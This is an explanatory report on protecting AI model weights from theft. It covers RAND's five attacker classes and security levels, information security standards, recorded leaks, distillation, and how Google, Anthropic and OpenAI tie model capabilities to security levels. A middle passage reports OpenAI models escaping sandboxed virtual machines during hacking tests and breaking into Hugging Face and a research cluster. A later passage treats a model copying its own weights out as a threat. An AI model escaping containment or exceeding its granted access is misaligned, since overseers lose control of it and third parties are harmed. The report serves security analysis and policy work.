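# Security levels and information security standards as benchmarks for protecting AI model weights

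## What is being protected, and what a security benchmark is

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. They determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, and they sit in files that anyone with the right access can copy. Weight security is the part of information security that tries to prevent such copying. A developer, its regulator and its competitors can easily disagree about whether the developer's protection is good enough, and a security benchmark is a published yardstick for judging the matter. (In AI the word "benchmark" more often means a set of test questions for a model. That sense plays no part here.)

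A frontier model, meaning one that matches or beats the most capable models of its day, involves other secrets besides its weights, including its architecture (the structure that the weights fill), training data and source code. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, concentrates on the weights because they combine everything expensive about a model, including computing power, data and improvements in method. The reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Weights are also easier to guard than the other secrets. An engineer can memorise an architecture, and many colleagues need to know it. Much training data comes from public sources. Hardly anyone needs to read the full set of weights, even though many people and programs use them every day.

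A thief who has the weights also needs only the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and computing power to run the model. RAND estimated that this computing power costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 750 words of text. The main reason to steal weights is that they cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make but a fraction of a cent per thousand tokens to use.

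The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, each stored as a 16-bit (two-byte) number, take up 2 × 10¹² bytes, or about 2 terabytes. That fits on a portable drive. Sending the weights over a network takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, or eighteen and a half days at ten megabits per second, which is slow enough that it might pass for ordinary traffic. RAND counted the size of frontier models as a help to the defender, because large transfers are easier to notice and block.

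That help has limits. Developers often store weights at lower precision to make a model cheaper to run. At 4 bits per number, the same model takes up 500 gigabytes, which cuts the slow transfer to under five days. A thief may accept rougher compression than a company with paying customers would. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) argues that such compression enables attackers to smuggle weights out of a data centre over a network. So 2 terabytes is a reasonable figure to plan with, but a defence that works only against transfers of that size would not stop the theft of a compressed copy.

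### Where the copies are

A model earns money only while its weights are loaded and running, so a developer can't simply lock the file away. A training cluster holds the newest version and usually a series of checkpoints, snapshots saved during training in case the run fails. Backups hold more copies. The inference servers, which answer users' requests, also need the weights. Each of their chips has at most a few hundred gigabytes of memory, so a provider has to spread the example model over several chips and repeat that arrangement many times to serve all its customers. Some of these machines may belong to a partner's cloud, where another company's staff run the building and maintain the hardware.

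Some of these places are more exposed than others. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for hiding weights in the memory of inference chips, notes that training tends to run on purpose-built clusters whose configuration the developer tightly controls. Inference has to run on rented chips, in shared data centres and at distant sites, and it uses the same unchanged checkpoint for millions of requests, which gives an attacker time. A benchmark that covered only the developer's headquarters and training cluster would therefore miss many of the places where weights are exposed.

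### Theft, misuse and imitation

Exfiltration means copying weights out of the systems where their owner keeps them. It can be done by an outsider, an employee, or in principle the model itself. It differs from misuse of the model through a product in ways that affect how much is worth spending on protection.

Someone who tries to misuse a model through a chatbot has to get past its training to refuse harmful requests, and often past separate filters on inputs and outputs. The provider can log the attempt, close the account and fix the weakness for every user at once. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) contrasts clever prompting, which produces unsafe behaviour for a while, with theft, which produces a copy with no constraints. The thief runs that copy on their own machines, where nobody is monitoring it, and can retrain it until it stops refusing.

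The owner also cannot get a stolen copy back. The evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights on purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how hosting sites can take such a model down, which deters casual users, but anyone determined can find a copy that somebody stored or posted elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues expect stolen weights to pose similar risks, possibly with none of the mitigations, because the most capable closed models would be held by people who face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures on a legitimate company. However, they also put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent tests. If that gap persists, much of the benefit of weight security is a limited period in which only the developer, with its safeguards in place,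 can offer a given capability, though that may still be very valuable.

Distillation means collecting a model's outputs in bulk and training a different model on them. It is easy to confuse with weight theft, but the imitator gets some of the original's abilities without accessing its weights, and works through the same interface as a paying customer. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that Chinese companies were systematically distilling American frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). The warning concerned six companies and four families of models: Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (eSecurity Planet, 2026, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*). RAND left the misuse of such interfaces out of its study, so a developer could meet the most demanding benchmark for weight security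 and still lose a good part of its lead to distillation.

### The record of theft

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. In 2024, RAND had already counted at least one irreversible leak of a then-leading model, and arguably a second. These findings are compatible because RAND counted leaks of weights that the developers, Meta and Mistral, had already given to outsiders. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone soon posted them for anyone to download. In January 2024, the chief executive of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed a leak that he traced to an employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak required a break-in, so the lesson is about whom to trust with a copy. The security benchmarks mainly address theft of closed weights, which means getting a copy that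 the developer never meant to leave its control.

In several breaches reported in 2026, attackers came close to AI companies' valuable assets, but there was no confirmed loss of weights. In May, attackers tampered with TanStack, a widely used open-source library, and through it reached the devices of two OpenAI employees. According to Reuters' *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue with open-source library* (2026), OpenAI said that the attackers took a limited amount of credential material from code repositories and that it had found no evidence of harm to its intellectual property.

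In July, during internal tests of hacking ability, several of OpenAI's models escaped the isolated virtual machines meant to contain them. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. According to The Record, Hugging Face found that some internal datasets and several service credentials had been accessed, but it found no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports no copying of weights, but OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model chiefly responsible and began to restrict access to weights further.

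In OpenAI's account, an agent first got unintended access to the internet on May 26. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May, but the alert that led the company to uncover the whole incident came on July 19, almost eight weeks after the first access. Transferring the example model out at ten megabits per second would take less than three weeks. Even a slow transfer can therefore finish before a well-funded developer understands an intrusion. This comparison doesn't estimate what could have happened in OpenAI's case, because the agents' access was interrupted during those weeks and internet access does not by itself give access to the weights.

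The absence of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that model weights are well protected, because skilled thieves could also go undetected. Copying leaves the original in place, so a victim may never notice. A government that had stolen a frontier model would have good reason to keep quiet about it. Companies can keep quiet too. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, observed in July 2026 that no rules in force required companies to publicly disclose failures to contain AI systems, and that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed any. Other companies may have had failures they did not disclose.

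### Why anyone wants a benchmark

If counting thefts cannot show which developers are secure, people have to judge the defences directly. At present each developer mostly does this alone. It decides which attackers to worry about, designs its protection accordingly and sensibly keeps the details secret, because they would help an attacker. RAND accepted this but objected that the consequences of a mistake reach well beyond the company. If a stolen model can help someone attack a power grid, one security team's unusual opinion about how much protection is enough becomes a matter of public safety. RAND proposed a shared understanding of how much security a company's measures actually provide.

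Different people want that understanding for different purposes. A regulator needs a standard to hold a company to. The company's board has to decide whether the security budget is adequate, and an increase over last year is weak evidence that it is. Strong protection also costs money and slows researchers down, so a developer that adopts it alone may fall behind its competitors. A common standard at least lets each developer see what the others have promised. So far, Bengio and colleagues report, some developers have committed to protecting their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment.

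Gekker and colleagues reached a similar view after consulting more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and related fields. They call for technical standards that provide measurable baselines. Protocols for auditing AI companies came seventh in their ranking of the most important priorities, which implies that adequate ones do not yet exist. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such audits, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit from its recommendations. RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. The paper is also not fully independent of RAND's 2024 study, since Sella Nevo of RAND and Dan Lahav, a co-founder of Irregular, helped write both. Some of the people who have done most to define the benchmarks would therefore be paid to apply them. This does not make the case for benchmarks wrong, and the argument from public risk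 does not depend on the survey.

### Three kinds of yardstick

In information security, a control is a single measure that an assessor can check, such as a locked server room or a rule that two people must approve any copying of weights. A standard is a published set of requirements. An audit examines whether an organisation does what it claims or what a standard requires, and is preferably done by someone independent. Benchmarks for weight security differ in what they measure.

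Some benchmarks grade protection by the attacker it can withstand. RAND's five security levels, for example, run from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. Regulators and boards care about which attackers a site can withstand, but nobody can measure this directly. An assessor has to infer it from the design of the defences and from staged attacks. Because real attackers improve, a site's level can also fall even if nothing at the site changes.

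Standards for security programmes cover how an organisation manages its security. ISO/IEC 27001, the best known, requires a company to identify its risks, decide how to handle them, make someone responsible and check that the work gets done. SOC 2, an American scheme, provides a related assurance in the form of an auditor's signed opinion on the company's controls. Hospitals, banks and AI developers can all use both. But the company has a large say in which risks it accepts, so a clean result is evidence of orderly management and only weak evidence of whether a foreign intelligence service could get in.

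A catalogue of controls, such as the US government's NIST SP 800-53, is a structured list of measures from which an organisation selects. An assessor can check each selected measure and get a fairly definite answer. The catalogue is less useful for judging overall security, because an organisation can have every selected measure in place and still leave a gap that a patient attacker finds.

An organisation can do well on both its security programme and its individual controls and still fail to stop an attacker. Suppose an engineer resigns and her last day is Friday. Her employer has a written procedure for departures, a manager responsible for it and an auditor who reviews it every year, so it does well as a security programme. It also has the relevant control from the catalogue, since her account stops working within an hour of her leaving. But she copied the files she wanted onto a drive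 on Wednesday, while her access was still legitimate.

Two founders who keep their files on one machine, in a locked room with no network connection and no usable ports, might have stopped her, but they would fail the audit because they have no written procedures. Or the employer's procedure might allow thirty days to close an account, a period that management considered, documented and approved. An auditor could then find the programme in good order even though the company did not meet a control that requires closure within a day.

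## How RAND defines attackers and security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) defined RAND's security levels by the attackers each level can withstand. They first sorted attackers into five classes, listed the ways someone could steal model weights, and estimated how well each class could carry out each one. They then asked what protection each class calls for.

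### How the authors gathered their evidence

RAND published an interim version in 2023. The final report draws mainly on 32 interviews (31, according to its concluding chapter). Fourteen interviewees held senior posts at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and four were independent AI experts who had previously worked at such companies. The others were six government specialists in national security, six prominent figures from the security industry and two experts on insider threats, meaning harm by people with legitimate access. More than half of the interviewees therefore worked, or had once worked, for the kind of company that the benchmarks are about. They know the systems best, but they may also be quick to think a burdensome measure unnecessary.

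RAND's researchers also read academic papers, commercial security reports, government documents and press coverage, mainly to support their statements and put them in context. Two peer reviewers criticised the draft: Josh Wallin of the Center for New American Security, a think tank, and Michael Vermeer of RAND itself. The interviewees sometimes disagreed sharply, and RAND cautioned that some recommendations might not have every expert's support.

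### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls its classes operational capacities, numbered OC1 to OC5. Each class describes an operation, so the same organisation can run operations of different classes. A capable criminal group counts as OC2 when it attacks targets at random, and as OC3 when it puts its full effort into one company. In the table below, "infrastructure" means the servers, tools and other attack equipment that the attacker already has.

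| Class | RAND's title | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million (far less for an insider) | Major infrastructure but no access; an insider has significant access |
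| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | One year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and the interception of communications |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The same state resources, plus infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades |

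An attacker's resources determine its class, and the class titles only give examples of who might belong. The classes are also cumulative. An OC4 operation can do whatever an OC3 operation can, so a defender concerned about a foreign intelligence service also has to guard against insiders.

Insiders fit the scale badly. A disgruntled researcher may have no hacking skills and no budget, but is in the same class as a syndicate of ten professionals. RAND grouped them because defending robustly against either takes a similar investment, though the measures needed only partly overlap. This grouping is a reasonable way to organise a security budget, but the label "OC3" alone gives little information about who the attacker is or how the attack would begin.

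The line between OC4 and OC5 depends more on how highly a state prioritises the target than on which state it is. RAND estimated that a top state can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. At the maximum budget, a hundred would cost $1 billion, as much as a single OC5 operation. This looks affordable for a large state. RAND cited a US defence budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and a press report that American spy agencies ran 231 cyber operations in 2011. So a developer should expect an OC4 operation if its model is among the hundred or so things that a leading state most wants to steal that year, and an OC5 operation only if the model is among the top handful.

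### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

An attack vector is a method that brings an attacker closer to the weights. Nevo and colleagues listed 38 of them. They included a vector if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully against a real system. Without such evidence, they included it if several experts said such attacks had happened in secret, or if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely to work. They left out attacks that seldom help someone steal weights, such as tampering with a model's training data.

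| Category | Vectors | A general example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | The WannaCry ransomware infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | An attacker got into Uber's systems in 2022 by deceiving staff |
| Undermining the access control system itself | 4 | American and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a maker of encryption devices, and weakened its products |
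| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | A company guards its main database and forgets a copy on a test server |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | An imitator trains a model on another model's answers |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | An eavesdropper picks up signals that computer equipment gives off |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Masked thieves stormed a data centre in Chicago |
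| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Attackers reached the retailer Target through its heating and ventilation contractor |
| Human intelligence | 5 | A foreign service bribes an employee |

Fewer than half of these vectors are hacking in the everyday sense. Fifteen fall under physical access, supply chains and human intelligence, which a company's software security team may not see as its job. Spending on one category does little to protect against the others. For example, a developer with flawless software can still lose its weights to a bribed technician. Distillation is the only misuse of public interfaces on RAND's list, and it is included because RAND defined its subject as the theft, copying or mimicry of weights.

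### Scoring each attack

The study centres on a table with a row for each attack vector and a column for each class of attacker. Each cell holds a score from 1 to 5 for the chance that a single operation would succeed. Each score covers a range of 20 percentage points, so 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent and 5 means more than 80 percent.

One row covers finding and exploiting individual zero-days. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker has not yet found or fixed, so no update protects against it. The five classes of attacker score 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5. These scores mean that an amateur has at most a 20 percent chance of success, an individual professional has 20 to 40 percent, a crime syndicate has 60 to 80 percent, and both classes of state operation have more than 80 percent.

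Prices help explain the pattern. RAND reported that a zero-day sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. An amateur with $1,000 can't buy one. A lone professional would spend the whole OC2 budget on the cheapest, although a skilled one might find a flaw without paying. A syndicate with $1 million can choose from a range of them, and states employ people to find their own. Zero-days can also remain usable for years. RAND cited its own 2017 research, in which a median of five years passed between an exploit developer discovering a flaw and an outsider detecting it.

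RAND counts an attack as a success if it moves the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain, so a syndicate's score of 4 for zero-days does not mean that it has a 60 to 80 percent chance of stealing a model. The experts assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only widely available protections, roughly RAND's lowest security level, plus any particular defence that the vector targets. Each score covers one attempt. If a lone professional has a 30 percent chance of success with a zero-day, the chance that at least one of three independent professionals succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent.

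RAND treated a score of 1 as "likely infeasible" and anything higher as feasible. By that standard, 10 of the 38 vectors are feasible for OC1, 15 for OC2, 29 for OC3, 37 for OC4 and all 38 for OC5, the only class RAND considered capable of a military takeover of the site. The largest increase is between OC2 and OC3, partly because each score reflects the class member best at that particular attack. The OC3 column therefore describes a composite attacker with a syndicate's technical skill and an employee's access, a combination few real attackers would have.

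Nine attack vectors are feasible only for states, including getting an agent hired by the target and defeating the physical protections built into hardware. RAND's text gives the number as eight in one place and about a dozen in another, so the figures people quote vary.

RAND then assigns each countermeasure against a given vector to the lowest security level whose matching attacker scores above 1. This puts measures against individual zero-days at the second level and measures against planted employees at the fourth. The threshold is lenient, since a vector with a 15 percent chance of success scores 1 and so requires no countermeasure, yet five independent attempts at 15 percent have a 56 percent chance of at least one success. Amateurs, lone professionals and criminals are numerous, so a developer that expects repeated attacks has reason to consider some of the vectors that RAND's rule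 excludes.

### Five security levels

RAND defined its security levels, SL1 to SL5, to match the five classes of attacker. Each level has a goal, which identifies the attackers the system should stop, and a benchmark, which lists example measures. Every level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Goal, in RAND's words: a system that… | Main measures that the benchmark adds |
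|---|---|---|
| SL1 | "can likely thwart amateur attempts" (OC1) | Encrypt the weights on a best-effort basis; log access to them; require a second proof of identity at login; install software updates within weeks; train new staff |
| SL2 | "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts" (OC2) | Keep weights on servers and off laptops; use physical security keys for login; monitor copies; hire outsiders to test the defences; keep a response team on call at all hours |
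| SL3 | "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" (OC3) | Store weights in a few central places; let staff use them only through interfaces that resist copying; require two people to approve sensitive code; run an insider threat programme; build two independent security layers |
| SL4 | "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" (OC4) | Isolate the storage; limit in hardware how fast data can leave; process weights inside protected chips (confidential computing); vet investors; build four independent layers |
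| SL5 | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the top institutions (OC5) | Store weights on a completely isolated network; verify key hardware mathematically; supervise everyone who enters; restrict suppliers to the most reliable; build eight independent layers |

The wording is weaker at SL5 than at the lower levels. From SL1 to SL4, the system "can likely" stop its attacker, which is a prediction. At SL5, someone "could plausibly" claim that it would. A plausible claim can be wrong, so even a developer that met the SL5 goal would not be promising that a determined superpower would fail. The goals at SL2, SL4 and SL5 also include the word "most", so they allow for some successful attacks. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach for anyone, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since proposed a design for facilities at that level.

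Unlike the higher levels, SL1 and SL2 are largely good practice that any careful technology company might follow, applied without gaps. For example, SL1 allows two weeks for routine updates to corporate devices, and up to a month in difficult cases. SL2 shortens this to seven days for personal devices and 21 days for production systems. RAND noted that insiders are among the biggest risks to a system at SL2, but they belong to OC3, so a developer that claims only SL2 is not claiming to protect against its own staff.

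Most of the new measures at SL3 follow from the assumption that the attacker already has an unexpected advantage, such as a zero-day or a job at the company. RAND suggested that at most 100 people be able to run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits output, at most 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies. An employee outside those groups would have much less to sell or leak.

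SL4 extends the distrust to ordinary software and general-purpose hardware, which RAND thought a defender should no longer rely on at the most critical points. The number of independent layers grows for the same reason. If one unknown flaw, or zero-day, is enough to get through a layer, an attacker with two may defeat two layers but will struggle with four. An attacker with fifty could defeat all four. The layers also have to be independent, because two layers that trust the same login system can both fall to one stolen password.

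RAND drew up these lists with five settings in mind: training, research, the developer's internal use, public access over the internet, and installation on another organisation's premises. A developer could reach a level in one setting but not in another.

### Goals and measures

RAND defines each security level by its goal. The benchmark is RAND's estimate of the minimum a system would need to meet that goal. A system can meet either one without meeting the other.

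A developer can adopt every measure on the SL3 list and still miss the goal. For example, if a research team has left an old copy of the weights unmonitored on a partner's cluster, a syndicate that finds it doesn't need to defeat any of the listed measures. Another developer may well meet the goal without two of those measures if it has designed its systems so that the attacks they address cannot reach the weights.

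"We are at SL3" can therefore mean that a developer can stop certain attackers or that it has implemented a list of measures. Assessors can check only the list directly. RAND recommended that a developer use the list to find out whether its protection consistently falls short of what experts expect at that level or achieves the same end by slightly different means. This is a more modest use than treating the list as the goal. On this reading, a developer missing a dozen measures should explain why, though a single missing measure proves little.

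### How much weight the method can bear

The scores help show which attacks a defender has to address. They do not measure whether the recommended defences work, because the experts imagined a victim with hardly any defences. RAND drew its evidence from interviews, workshops and documents. It did not have a red team (specialists hired to attack a system) with OC3 resources attack a system with every SL3 measure in place. The word "likely" in the goal therefore rests on the experts' opinion that the list of measures is good enough. This is the weakest part of the argument, and more precise scores would not strengthen it.

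The way RAND collected the scores is also a reason for some caution. Experts gave initial estimates, commented on a draft table and then discussed the scores at in-person workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. An unchallenged score may therefore mean that the experts agreed, or that few of them looked at it closely. Because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, the published scores are a rough centre of opinion rather than an average. RAND overruled experts when the evidence plainly contradicted them, for instance if they called an attack infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out. The table shows only a single whole number in each cell, so a reader cannot tell a score that everyone accepted from a compromise between a 2 and a 5.

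Nevo and colleagues described in general terms where the experts differed. The experts largely agreed about OC1 to OC3 and about conventional hacking, but disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5, and about physical access, supply chains and human intelligence. For attacks specific to AI, most agreed only that they were very unsure. RAND warned that the nature of the attack could change very rapidly for seven vectors, including all five AI-specific ones.

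The benchmarks are therefore least certain where developers most need guidance. Any competent security firm can advise on amateurs and petty criminals, but state attackers are harder to defend against and the public evidence about them is thin. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. RAND concluded that its estimates might understate the threat, both for this reason and because capable states probably have methods that no outsider has yet discovered. The estimates also assume a foreign state acting in secret. A developer whose own government might use force or legal pressure against it would find its weights much harder to protect.

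Expert opinion on the security levels followed a similar pattern. The experts converged on SL1 and SL2. At SL3 they argued over details, with some wanting the whole level slightly higher and others slightly lower. They disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If either view is right, much of the upper half of the scale is pointless. RAND's levels fall between these views, which seems sensible, though the interviews alone are not enough to establish that this is correct.

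Two measures were especially contentious. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a reduction unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Some considered limits on how fast data can leave a system extremely useful and inexpensive, while others considered them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The experts generally agreed more easily on which measures to list than on which mattered most. A developer that skips one measure therefore has no good way to know how much security it has given up.

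RAND measured its classes of attacker in people, months and dollars, which were already imprecise measures of capability in 2024. The budget covers only the operation itself, and a state that has spent decades on tools and intelligence can mount its next attack for a small fraction of what a newcomer would pay. RAND itself warned against estimating security from the price of a break-in for this reason. The measures become even less precise if AI systems can do skilled hacking cheaply, since a lone attacker could then reach OC3 capability without OC3's staff or money.

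RAND has nevertheless kept the definitions. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended the scheme from weights to the techniques and know-how behind a model, and reprinted the descriptions of all five attacker classes and all five levels unchanged. They renamed the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level", to distinguish them from a parallel set for know-how. Their list has 44 attack vectors. They also partly supplied the missing test of defences by asking experts to rate how feasible each attack was and how well security measures could counter it, then adjusting the levels where the two were out of balance. However, these ratings were the opinions of 20 participants, and they concerned know-how rather than weights.

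### Neither a standard nor a compliance regime

RAND stated that its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and that they should inform a security team's decisions, not replace them. Some measures are precise enough to check, such as 256-bit encryption or a seven-day limit for updates, but others are vague. For example, the SL4 measures include "significant investment in advanced security systems" and a security team with more capacity than at SL3. Two auditors could reasonably disagree about whether a company meets either one. The lists also give no rule for deciding when an alternative measure is good enough, or how many gaps a developer can have before it drops to a lower level.

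In a later study of how regulators enforce security in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, RAND identified four foundations of a compliance regime: capable institutions with leadership, security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. The 2024 benchmarks are a first draft of the security requirements, but they do not cover the other three foundations or specify how much protection a particular model should have.

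### Why RAND published them anyway

RAND defined fixed security levels mainly because existing frameworks had moved away from them. General guidance on digital security, such as the Cybersecurity Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, had dropped fixed levels in favour of having each organisation define its own requirements. RAND thought this was reasonable, perhaps even beneficial, where a company risks only its own money, but a problem for frontier AI, because two companies that both say they are protected against states may mean very different things.

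More specialised fields had kept prescriptive rules. RAND pointed to standards for industrial control systems and cryptographic hardware, where the systems are similar enough for one set of requirements to make sense. It judged that frontier models were similar enough to justify moving in that direction. It acknowledged that a company might work through a fixed list and neglect its own particular weaknesses, so it offered the measures as a starting point for each developer to adapt, and invited corrections.

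Anthropic and OpenAI had both published voluntary safety policies in late 2023. Policies of this kind often tied a model's risks to the attackers its security should withstand, but the companies had not yet set out concrete plans for that security. RAND designed its levels to fit such policies and offered them as a rough blueprint.

RAND listed several steps that it thought most developers could take within about a year and had not yet fully taken, such as reducing the number of people with access to the weights and setting up insider threat programmes. Defences against the most capable states would require new hardware and differently built data centres, which RAND thought might take around five years to develop and install. A developer that waited for the experts to agree about SL4 and SL5 would then still have most of that work to do.

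## Choosing a level for a given model

RAND's scale grades defences but does not match them to models. Developers do that themselves in voluntary safety frameworks, which they write and can amend. A developer picks a dangerous ability, such as helping an untrained person make a biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold, which is the level of that ability at which the risk becomes severe. The developer then assigns a degree of protection to the threshold and tests new models to see whether they have crossed it.

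For any class of attacker, the expected harm from theft is roughly the chance that the attacker gets the weights, multiplied by the harm that the copy would add to what would have happened anyway. A higher security level reduces the chance of theft, but it costs money and slows research. Developers who agree on a model's capabilities can still choose different levels because they disagree about who would steal it, what the thief would do with it and what other models are already available.

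The table compares Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Anthropic separates its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's entries for cyberattacks and manipulation come from an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). ASL-3 is Anthropic's own grade, which for security means strong protection against non-state attackers.

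| If a model can… | Google | Anthropic's own plan | Anthropic's advice to the industry | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help novices make known chemical or biological weapons | Security Level 2+ | At least ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft | "High" security controls |
| Help experts make novel ones | No separate threshold | At least ASL-3 | Roughly SL4 | Halt development until a "Critical" standard exists |
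| Greatly assist cyberattacks | Security Level 2+ | No level set (2025) | No level set (2025) | "High" controls, or a halt if "Critical" |
| Manipulate people in high-stakes settings | Security Level 2+ | No level set (2025) | No level set (2025) | No level set |
| Substantially speed up AI research | SL3 | Research into far stronger security, if progress doubles | Roughly SL4, if progress doubles | "High" controls |
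| Fully automate AI research | SL4, if the whole field adopts it | Research into far stronger security | Roughly SL4 | Halt development until a "Critical" standard exists |

The thresholds in a row are similar but not identical, so companies can recommend different levels of security for the same model. For a model that doubles the pace of AI progress without replacing any team of researchers, Google would probably recommend SL3 and Anthropic would recommend roughly SL4. OpenAI would probably ask for its High controls, because its Critical threshold requires either a superhuman AI researcher or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

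### Google's Security Level 2+

Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It identifies them by tracing the foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and working out the minimum abilities the model would need. For each threshold, it recommends a security level, which it describes as the minimum the whole frontier AI field should apply.

Security Level 2+ is Google's addition to RAND's scale. It starts from SL2, which RAND designed to stop most lone professionals, and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. Google's examples include a dedicated team for insider risk, background checks on staff with sensitive access, and checks of training data for tampering. Others are processing untrusted inputs in isolated environments, simulating attacks by well-resourced adversaries, and searching for intruders, with a response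 team on call at all hours. Google raised the security level for its three misuse thresholds to SL2+ in version 3.1, in April 2026.

Google's 2+ is meant to address largely the same attackers that SL3 should stop, those in RAND's OC3 class, yet Google lists SL3 as a separate, higher level. The difference seems to be confidence. RAND's goal for SL3 is a system that "can likely thwart" these attackers, while Google describes 2+ only as designed to address the risks from them. The examples fit this reading, since measures that prevent anyone from acting alone appear in Google's description of SL3 but not of 2+. Background checks make a company less likely to hire a thief, but requiring two people to approve each copy also stops a thief the checks missed.

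Google's reasons for stopping at 2+ differ between the three misuse thresholds:

- For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it accepts that a leak of the weights could be highly damaging, because some of these weapons are hard to defend against. But it expects the people who would gain most from the model to have low to medium resources, and thinks them unlikely to be capable of an OC3 theft.
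- For cyberattacks, it accepts that well-resourced states might want the model. It expects automated defences and adaptation by society to offset much of the harm, so that higher security is probably not worth its cost to innovation.
- For manipulation, it expects harm to develop more slowly, which would give society time to respond. It calls this threshold exploratory.

The argument about cyberattacks assumes that defenders will have comparable tools by the time the thief does, which is not guaranteed. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it would soon release its Astra model, it restricted the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would prevent some legitimate defensive work. Someone who stole the weights of such a model could remove the restrictions,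 while most defenders would still be subject to them. A developer that restricts a capability more tightly can therefore rely less on widespread defensive use to offset a theft.

Google recommends SL3 once a model has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates. A thief could use such a model to build more powerful ones, with lasting effects on society's ability to govern AI. Google does not recommend SL4 at this stage because it expects the acceleration to come from models combined with workflows, which would make the weights alone less valuable. It recommends SL4 once a model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost. A thief with enough computing power could then quickly reach much more dangerous capabilities, and Google considers exceptional security warranted even if it substantially hinders innovation.

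Google adopts RAND's goals and principles but not its benchmark measures. If Google claimed to have reached SL3, it would therefore mean that its protection is about as strong as RAND intended, not that, for example, at most 20 people can copy the weights. This is consistent with RAND's advice, but it leaves outsiders with little to check.

Google considers RAND's security levels the most useful reference available and applies them to a threat RAND did not design them for, a model that copies its own weights out of the developer's systems. But such a model is already running inside those systems, possibly with extensive permissions, so a scale based on an outside attacker's staff and budget is a poor guide to what it could do.

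### Which attackers ASL-3 covers

Anthropic grades its protections by AI Safety Level (ASL), and at first set separate security and deployment standards for each level. In the 2025 policy, Anthropic described ASL-2 security as likely to stop most opportunistic attackers. It required ASL-3 security for a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use weapons of mass destruction, or could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. ASL-4 security was meant to protect against theft by states. Anthropic said it would need at least this much security for a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress, and expected to need it for one that substantially helped a moderately resourced state's weapons programme.

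Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 cover different attackers, despite their similar numbering. SL3 should stop insiders as well as crime syndicates. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy to exclude "sophisticated insiders" and "state-compromised insiders" from the scope of ASL-3 security (Anthropic, 2026). The previous version explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised.

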